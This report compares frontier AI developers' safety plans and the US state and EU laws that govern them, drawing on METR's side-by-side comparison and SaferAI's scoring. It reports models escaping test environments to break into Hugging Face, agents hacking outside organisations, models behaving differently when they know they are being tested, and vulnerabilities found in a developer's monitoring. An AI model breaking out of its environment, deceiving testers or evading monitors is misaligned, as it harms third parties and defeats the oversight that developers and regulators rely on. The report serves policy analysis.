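# Common baselines for evaluating and verifying AI developers' safety plans

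## What safety plans are and why they are hard to compare

A safety plan is a document in which a company explains how it will identify, limit and govern the severe risks that its highly capable AI models may create. Most plans cover large-scale dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic calls its plan a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Legislators tend to call them "frontier AI frameworks", where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the time.

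Each company writes its safety plan for its own models and in its own terms. To judge whether one plan is stricter than another, or whether any is strict enough, a regulator or outside researcher needs a baseline, meaning a fixed set of criteria, required results or rules of evidence to apply to every plan. Baselines are hard to build partly because of how companies have written their plans and partly because of the kind of risk the plans address.

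### From company policy to legal duty

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first plan that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that this first version defined levels of capability and attached protections to each. The plan also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

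At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish safety plans. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published plans, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It did not count similar documents from IBM and Samsung. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the company plans, and the law now requires some of what companies first did voluntarily.

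### The usual parts of a plan

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest side-by-side comparison of the twelve plans, which it divides into nine parts. The central part is the capability threshold, a level of measured ability in a model at which the plan calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers derive thresholds from threat models, which describe plausible ways a model could lead to catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Automating AI research could also bring on the other dangers faster. Thresholds give the plans an if-then form: if tests show that a model can do a certain thing, the developer must have certain protections ready.

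Safety plans differ in how and when they call for models to be tested. A model that fails a task when testers ask it once in plain words may succeed when they give it tools, let it try many times or train it a little further. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation, and some plans commit the developer to it. Tests can take place during training, before release and after it.

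There are two main kinds of protection. Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do. Someone who steals a copy of them can run the model without the developer's filters. Deployment safeguards apply to the model in use and include classifiers that screen questions and answers, user identity checks, and monitoring for misuse.

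Safety plans also set conditions for halting if the protections are not ready. OpenAI, for instance, has two thresholds for each risk it tracks. At "High" it will not deploy a model until it has dealt with the risk, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards even while the model is in development. Finally, the plans include provisions for accountability and for revising the plan itself. Anthropic has put a named officer in charge of its policy, lets staff report breaches anonymously, and has committed to commissioning an outside review of its procedures about once a year.

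METR counted how many developers have adopted each part, and the counts changed little between its March and December 2025 editions.

| Part | Plans with it, March 2025 | Plans with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Weight security | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
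| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Revision of the plan | 12 | 12 |

These figures record only whether a part is present, not how strong it is. xAI and Microsoft both count as having capability thresholds, but xAI ties its thresholds to numerical scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), while Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions because they give it more flexibility. Whether a part counts as present can also depend on how it is defined. METR does not credit NVIDIA with capability thresholds, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes NVIDIA's five-step risk score in its table of "risk tiers or equivalent".

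### One risk in three plans

The differences are easier to see on a single risk, such as a model that could help people with modest training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Three plans cover this risk: version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025); version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026; and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

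| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help makes possible | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Making or obtaining, and also deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
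| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | None stated for this threshold | A world without generative AI |
| Response | No deployment until the risk is "sufficiently minimized" | Protections at least as strong as the present ones | A recommended level of security against non-state attackers and insiders |

The three thresholds look similar but can classify the same model differently. Suppose a model could coach a science graduate through making a small amount of a known agent but could not help with spreading it. On a plain reading, that model would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's classification would depend on an estimate of expected harm, and the model might fall into a lower tier that the company added in April 2026 for harm that is "significant but not severe" (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*).

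Every threshold of this kind concerns uplift, the extra ability that a model gives someone beyond what that person already had. The amount of uplift depends on the baseline. A current model adds a great deal compared with the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, but less compared with the best models of 2023, the year Anthropic uses for a separate threshold on novel weapons. Two developers using different baselines could therefore run the same experiment and report different amounts of uplift.

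It is harder to compare how firmly developers commit to their plans. OpenAI states its commitment without exceptions, but it also decides when it has sufficiently minimised a risk. Anthropic lists measures it will maintain, including classifiers, access controls and rewards for outsiders who find ways round its filters, but says it cannot give guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. Since February 2026 it has also separated its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

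This differs greatly from the 2023 plan's promise to pause, but it does not necessarily mean that Anthropic has become less willing to stop. The company remains free to pause when the plan does not require it. In November 2026, it suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Readers could not have predicted that decision from the plan's text alone.

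The same term can also have different consequences in different plans. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, a "High" rating means that OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls, Meta does not release the model, and Microsoft does further review and mitigation.

Safety plans are also hard to compare because developers revise them often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in one of them it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own plan in August. METR's December 2025 comparison already relies on outdated versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's plans. Reviewers must also decide which document to read, because some developers now keep a second one for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published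 a Frontier Governance Framework in May to relate its practices to Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those rules.

### Three questions for a reviewer

Even when a reviewer has the right document and understands its terms, asking whether the plan is any good combines three questions that require different evidence.

Adequacy is whether the plan would be enough if the developer followed it. For example, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, objected that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. Adherence is whether the developer follows the plan. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. Effectiveness is whether the measures work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release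 Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio (2026) reported that an early variant of an OpenAI model, examined with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening.

A developer can follow its safety plan even if the plan is inadequate. After its late evaluations, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed testing produces poorer elicitation. That may well be right, but anyone who checked adherence afterwards would have been applying a looser rule. Finding that Anthropic had followed it would not have shown whether six months is short enough, given how fast these models improve.

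A developer can follow its safety plan fully even if the plan leaves the hardest case for later. The gap at OpenAI's Critical threshold looked theoretical in April 2025, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach that threshold in cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI was already working on new safeguards, including monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs.

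SecureBio's result also needs careful interpretation, because the variants with full production safeguards refused throughout and OpenAI supplied a corrected variant after SecureBio reported the problem. One layer of protection had failed while another worked, and the testers could see this only because OpenAI had given them versions of the model that the public never receives. Outsiders can examine adequacy, at least in part, from the published text, but they need internal records to examine adherence and access to the model and its safeguards to examine effectiveness.

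### Rules on means, results and management

Regulators in older industries have faced a related problem, and they can choose from three kinds of rule. A rule on means prescribes what a firm must do or install, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A rule on results, or performance-based requirement, sets an outcome, such as a limit on emissions, and leaves the method to the firm. A rule on management requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and carry it out. Food safety law, for example, requires processors to work out where contamination could enter their production line and set up controls at those points.

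In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer explained when each kind fits. They divided a firm's activity into planning, acting and producing outputs, and noted that a regulator can step in at any stage. Their argument depends on two conditions.

One condition is how similar the firms are. If they run much the same operations, a regulator can find a method that works for all of them and require it. If they differ, the same requirement will be wasteful for some firms and useless for others. The other condition is whether the regulator can measure the outcome at a reasonable cost. If it can, a rule on results is attractive even for very different firms, since each will look for its own cheapest way to comply. When the firms differ and the outcome is hard to measure, neither kind of rule works well, and the fallback is to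 require firms to plan. Required planning draws on what firms know about their own operations, but the regulator has to judge plans written by people who know far more than it does, and a firm with little interest in the goal can produce a good document without changing anything else.

AI developers come close to meeting both conditions for the fallback. The twelve companies in METR's comparison include a chip maker, a start-up that builds coding models, and a supplier whose plan focuses on risks to its business customers. Their methods also change quickly. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then make it safe. A regulator writing a rule today would therefore have to guess at these details.

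Outcomes are even harder to compare, because the result that matters is the absence of a catastrophe, and a year without one shows very little about whether the safeguards were good enough. Tests have to stand in for that result, and they are imperfect substitutes. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and that researchers doubt whether red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, gives reproducible results. Developers' plans also typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use. The underlying problem is that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, as METR noted in March 2025, and no test can settle that disagreement.

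The argument for leaving matters to the developer fits some parts of a plan better than others. Rules on means seem plausible for weight security, since every developer that keeps its weights private has much the same kind of asset to protect, and Anthropic's recommendations already refer to a scale of security levels from the think tank RAND. Test dates and reporting channels are also easy to check. The argument is strongest for thresholds and for the judgement that a risk is low enough, which are the parts a reviewer would most like to compare.

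Rules that require safety plans make the plans hard to compare because they let each developer define its own thresholds, select its own evidence and decide how much risk to accept. Two companies can therefore both comply in full while running quite different risks. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in its own policy, where it asks developers for strong arguments instead of fixed measures. It notes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and would prefer that third parties judge the arguments of all the leading developers.

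### Outside audits

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that external assessment of whether developers comply with their plans remained limited, partly because most plans were recent and public information was scarce, and partly because "there are no standardised external audits". They judged the plans to be the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but considered their effectiveness uncertain.

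Outside scrutiny has grown since then, but there is still no common standard for it. METR published reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and of a section on automated research in a later risk report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and that the White House has urged similar steps on the rest of the industry.

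These arrangements go deeper than a reading of published documents, but a good result for one company is hard to compare with a good result for another. The annual review that Anthropic plans to commission will cover whether it followed its main procedures, but not the substance of its decisions. In July 2026 the company wrote that there were not yet any well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its risk reports, and it called its own efforts an experiment. In November Amodei proposed that Congress make testing and auditing part of any law on frontier AI.

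## What the laws require a plan to contain

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each specified what a safety plan must cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. The third state law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, was signed by Governor J.B. Pritzker on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

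The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and developers may comply with the Act by other means.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of an emerging consensus that rules for frontier models should centre on implementing and publishing safety plans. The three states' laws agree closely, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard because developers sell the same models across the country. The European text calls for more content in a plan but less public disclosure of it.

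### Who must have a plan

Under the state laws, a developer's duties depend on how much computing went into training its model and on its revenue. A model counts as "frontier" if training it, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety plan. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

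The AI Act has no revenue test. Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have risk-management duties in the EU but none under the three state laws.

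The risks a plan must cover also differ. The states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Code also requires signatories to assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it adds harmful manipulation of people and sets no minimum number of victims.

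### Ten topics and their European counterparts

The three state laws list the same ten topics in almost the same words. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

| Topic | California, New York and Illinois: the plan describes how the developer... | EU Code: the developer... |
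|---|---|---|
| Outside standards | Incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | Keeps its plan at the state of the art |
| Capability thresholds | Defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Sets and justifies measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached |
| Safeguards | Applies mitigations based on those assessments | Outlines the safeguards for each tier and makes them robust against attack |
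| Decision to proceed | Reviews assessments and the adequacy of mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable, allowing a safety margin |
| Outside assessors | Uses third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | Brings in independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Revision | Revisits and updates the plan, and what triggers an update | Sets out its process for updating the plan |
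| Weight security | Secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | Names the attackers it means to withstand and protects against them |
| Incidents | Identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Tracks, documents and reports serious incidents |
| Internal governance | Makes sure that staff carry out these processes | Assigns responsibility for each risk and provides the resources |
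| Internal use | Manages risks from its own use of its models, including evasion of oversight | Assesses risk over the model's whole life, including development |
| Forecasts | Not on the list | Estimates when its models will reach higher tiers |

The state list omits some of the nine parts that METR looks for. It does not mention conditions for halting, which most published plans contain, so a company could delete them from its plan and still address every topic on the list. The states also do not ask how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, or how often they test. The state list does have separate entries for incidents and internal use, which METR's list lacks.

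### What the public sees and what the regulator sees

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for plans | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The Commission's AI Office |
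| Public documents | The plan and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the plan and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For the regulator only | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | As in California | As in California | The full plan and model reports; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
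| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws require developers to publish their plans. A developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require developers to send the full text to the state. New York's regulator may consider requiring developers to send it their plans.

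When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow the plan. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable, which should make them easier to compare.

Under the Code, the AI Office gets the whole plan within five business days after the developer confirms it, but the public may get only a summary. A company's American and European plans may be different documents, and outside researchers will usually learn more from the American one, while the AI Office will usually learn more from the European one.

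All three states keep incident reports and summaries of internal risks out of public records. They also define reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts even without injury, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

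In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. On a plain reading, SB 53 would probably not require OpenAI to report a break-in like this if it injured nobody, unless the models had also deceived the company.

### Mapping a plan onto the list

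A regulator can list the ten topics as row headings in a table and look for the passage in the plan that covers each one. The regulator first has to choose which document to check. For OpenAI, that would probably be the Frontier Governance Framework it keeps for legal purposes, but its better-known Preparedness Framework illustrates the method.

The reviewer would enter OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels under capability thresholds. Under both safeguards and the decision to proceed, the reviewer would enter OpenAI's rule that it will not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. These entries fill all three rows, but the list does not require the reviewer to judge whether High is set at the right level or what counts as sufficient.

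Other passages are harder to place. Anthropic's planned yearly outside review fits better under internal governance than under outside assessors, because it will cover only procedures. The statutory topic of outside assessors concerns third parties who assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports belong there. Listing both under outside assessors would overstate how much outsiders examine the risks themselves.

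Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each of its thresholds. A recommendation is weaker than a commitment, but it still describes an approach to security, so the row for weight security is full. The state list includes the word "adequacy" under the decision to proceed, but there the developer reviews the adequacy of its own mitigations, and the plan only has to describe how it does so.

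The Code gives a reviewer more to check. The reviewer can see whether the risk tiers are measurable, whether the plan includes a tier the model has not yet reached, and whether it contains a safety margin and a forecast of when the developer will reach the next tier. These are still checks on how the developer has built its argument. The developer chooses where to draw the tiers and how much risk to accept. It must justify both choices, but the Code gives no figure to judge them against.

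### European enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and order a company to correct its practices. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to an earlier article by Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

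The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, infers that the Office now expects providers to have worked out whether their models carry systemic risk, drafted the documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August.

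By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the investigation as the first test of enforcement. None of these accounts mentions a fine. The investigation has raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Code applies to development as well as release, but it is a voluntary way to comply with the Act and cannot extend what the Act covers. The state laws are clearer because they define catastrophic risk to include risk from developing and storing a model, and they list internal use as a separate topic.

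The episode also showed how much a regulator with strong formal powers can still depend on companies to tell it what has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, Gao reported.

### Whether a description is enough

In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 was a good first step but would be inadequate as a federal standard. Its main complaint was that the law "does not require any level of sufficiency" in what companies promise. A developer could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could later drop a commitment by publishing a new version of the plan. If it found a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 would not require it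 to reduce that risk.

The text of the law supports most of this. A developer must comply with its own plan, so the plan creates a duty to provide only the safeguards it promises. It is more doubtful that the do-nothing plan would comply, since the Attorney General could argue that a developer with nothing to say on a topic has not described its approach to that topic. A plan with a thin paragraph on each topic would probably comply.

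The group cited the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed as a better model. That version required reasonable safety protocols and told developers not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, so a court could have judged whether a company had done enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced it with a law aligned with California's, removing the reasonableness test before it took effect.

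Hochul had a point, because there was no agreed level of acceptable risk, and a company told to be reasonable would have learned what that meant only when a court ruled against it. The amended law is easier to comply with and to enforce, but courts can no longer reject a plan because its safeguards are too weak.

SB 53's defenders see the missing standard as a matter of timing. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits. The report says SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies a way to verify their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better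 rules. The report calls the law a critical first step and says others should follow.

This is a good argument for collecting evidence before fixing a standard, though it comes partly from people close to the law. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the state study that first outlined the "trust but verify" approach, and he has since joined Anthropic. The argument also depends on verification, which is the weaker part of SB 53. The law provides for incident reports, summaries of internal risks and protection for whistleblowers, but it doesn't require routine outside checks. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030. The enacted law does not, and of the three states only Illinois requires them. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its capacity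 for evaluation and assessment.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the law's yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports form a continuous feedback loop, and that its standard for catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. The law does create a feedback loop, but a looser one than this suggests. A developer must review its plan every year but update it only "as appropriate", and may set a different reasonable schedule for the summaries. The duty of care is hard to find in the text. California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own plan, but not for carelessness about a risk that the plan does not address.

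Much of the disagreement comes from judging SB 53 for different purposes. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered it as a federal law and noted that Congress can take years to amend a statute, even when everyone agrees on the need. SB 53 is easier to defend as a state experiment that legislators revisit often. How far it can improve without new legislation depends partly on the regulator. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in plans among the choices California must make early on, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to make rules about a plan's contents. New York's regulator has broad power to make rules implementing that state's law, and could use it to define "in detail".

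If the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, became law, independent organisations with a federal licence would assess whether each very large developer's plan is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if properly followed, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three state lists contains a test of adequacy.

### Rules on revising a plan

All three states require a large developer to review its plan at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws do not define "material". The developer does not need anyone's approval for the change, and the new version may be weaker than the old one. The 30 days run from the date of the change, so the public may be reading a plan that the developer has already replaced for up to a month.

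Americans for Responsible Innovation is therefore right that a developer can discard a commitment quickly, but the developer must publish its justification. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to that justification.

Signatories of the Code must log what they changed and why, and must give the AI Office the new version within five business days. They must also assess the plan's adequacy and their adherence to it every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think that either is lacking. The states require only a "review" of the plan.

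Anthropic moved to a six-month interval between evaluations before any of these rules applied. California would require a company making that change today to publish it and give a reason. The Code would also require the company to consider whether the longer interval was adequate, and the AI Office could question its conclusion.

### Fines and vague promises

All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep its promises few and vague. Suppose one company promises to evaluate its models every three months and another promises to do so regularly. Both finish a round of tests three days after the three-month mark, as Anthropic did in 2024. Only the first company has broken its plan, even though both did the same thing.

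The fines alone are too small to make this a powerful incentive. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the smallest that needs a plan, California's maximum fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so a three-day delay would presumably bring a much smaller one. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit from the Attorney General might hurt more than the fine. But a company that wants to reassure customers or governments has reason to be specific.

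The freedom to revise further weakens the incentive to be vague. A precise commitment is less risky if a company can withdraw it by publishing a new version and a reason. The two complaints about SB 53, that it rewards vagueness and that it lets developers rewrite their commitments, therefore partly offset each other. But a company cannot use a revision to excuse a deadline it has already missed, so vague wording remains most attractive for promises that a company might break by accident.

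Developers' actions so far are consistent with the incentive but do not prove that it influenced them. OpenAI has a separate document for legal purposes, as one would expect of a company trying to limit its liability. This might not work, because the state laws define a plan as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition too. Anthropic has narrowed what it promises to do alone, but it cited competition as the reason, not the threat of fines. METR's counts show no retreat during 2025, but the last count came before SB 53 took effect, and the counts do not measure how firm a commitment is.

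A vague plan protects a company less in Europe. The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties under the AI Act, whatever the company's plan promises, and a signatory whose risk tiers are too loose to measure has already departed from the Code. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, so its lawyers might well prefer a detailed plan they could defend to a vague one that left the Commission to decide what the company should have done.

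## Scoring plans against a common checklist

A regulator who maps a plan onto the statutory topics learns whether the developer has described each one, but not how well. Several groups of researchers have gone further by scoring how fully each plan meets a fixed list of criteria and combining the results into a number or a grade. Readers can then compare a dozen plans quickly and see which parts most of them lack. But the scores depend heavily on what the researchers decide to count, and readers may learn little about a company's conduct from a score for its plan's text.

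### From criteria to a score

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the same twelve plans that METR compared.

The researchers first chose 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and sorted them into four dimensions. Risk identification covers finding dangers and working out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results require which protections. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the public learns.

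A plan scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard, with levels at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in between. The levels are closer together at the ends to separate a bare mention from no mention.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was. Risk identification, for example, has three parts: classifying known risks (40%), looking for unknown ones (20%) and modelling how risks could turn into harm (40%). Anthropic scored 37.5%, 0% and 28.5% on these parts. Its score for the dimension is therefore 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5, or about 26%.

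One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies and the reasons for them sound. The team scored twelve plans on 65 criteria and published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the plans and suggestions for improvement. The commentary is more than 100,000 words long.

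### SaferAI's results

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
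| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The researchers deliberately chose an aspirational standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The scores look very low, which the researchers accept may be natural in a field this new. There is no pass mark, and Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it has dealt with a third of the risk.

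The last row of the table gives a more practical comparison: the score a company would get if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had written down on each criterion. That score is 51%, almost three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without devising new practices. Whether a company could carry out such a plan is less certain. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company with less capable models may find it easier to make an ambitious promise because it is under less pressure to act on it.

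The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where the median score is 20% and the best practices combined would score 75%. Companies can adopt risk committees, risk officers and internal audit from banking or nuclear power, but few have. Only Anthropic has a dedicated executive risk officer, and only G42 has a formal risk committee at management level. In analysis and evaluation, even the best practices combined would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because companies haven't adopted existing methods, while risk analysis may need methods that nobody has developed yet.

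Some items are weak in every plan. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk nobody has yet identified, or on setting a measurable target for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, and all scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the largest risk they will accept. Plans for preventing loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median of 6%.

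G42 placed third, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write its plan. A company that takes advice from the people who write the criteria has an advantage in meeting them. This does not show that the score is wrong, and readers can check the published reasons for it.

### Promises that leave room for discretion

SaferAI gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One purpose of a plan is to settle in advance how a company will respond to a danger, so that outsiders can examine the decision before the danger appears. They cannot do this if the company has not committed to a response.

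Most companies made no firm commitment on the most important decision, whether to stop. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" under certain conditions. OpenAI left all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Several companies also promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but without those details outsiders cannot judge whether the company is prepared.

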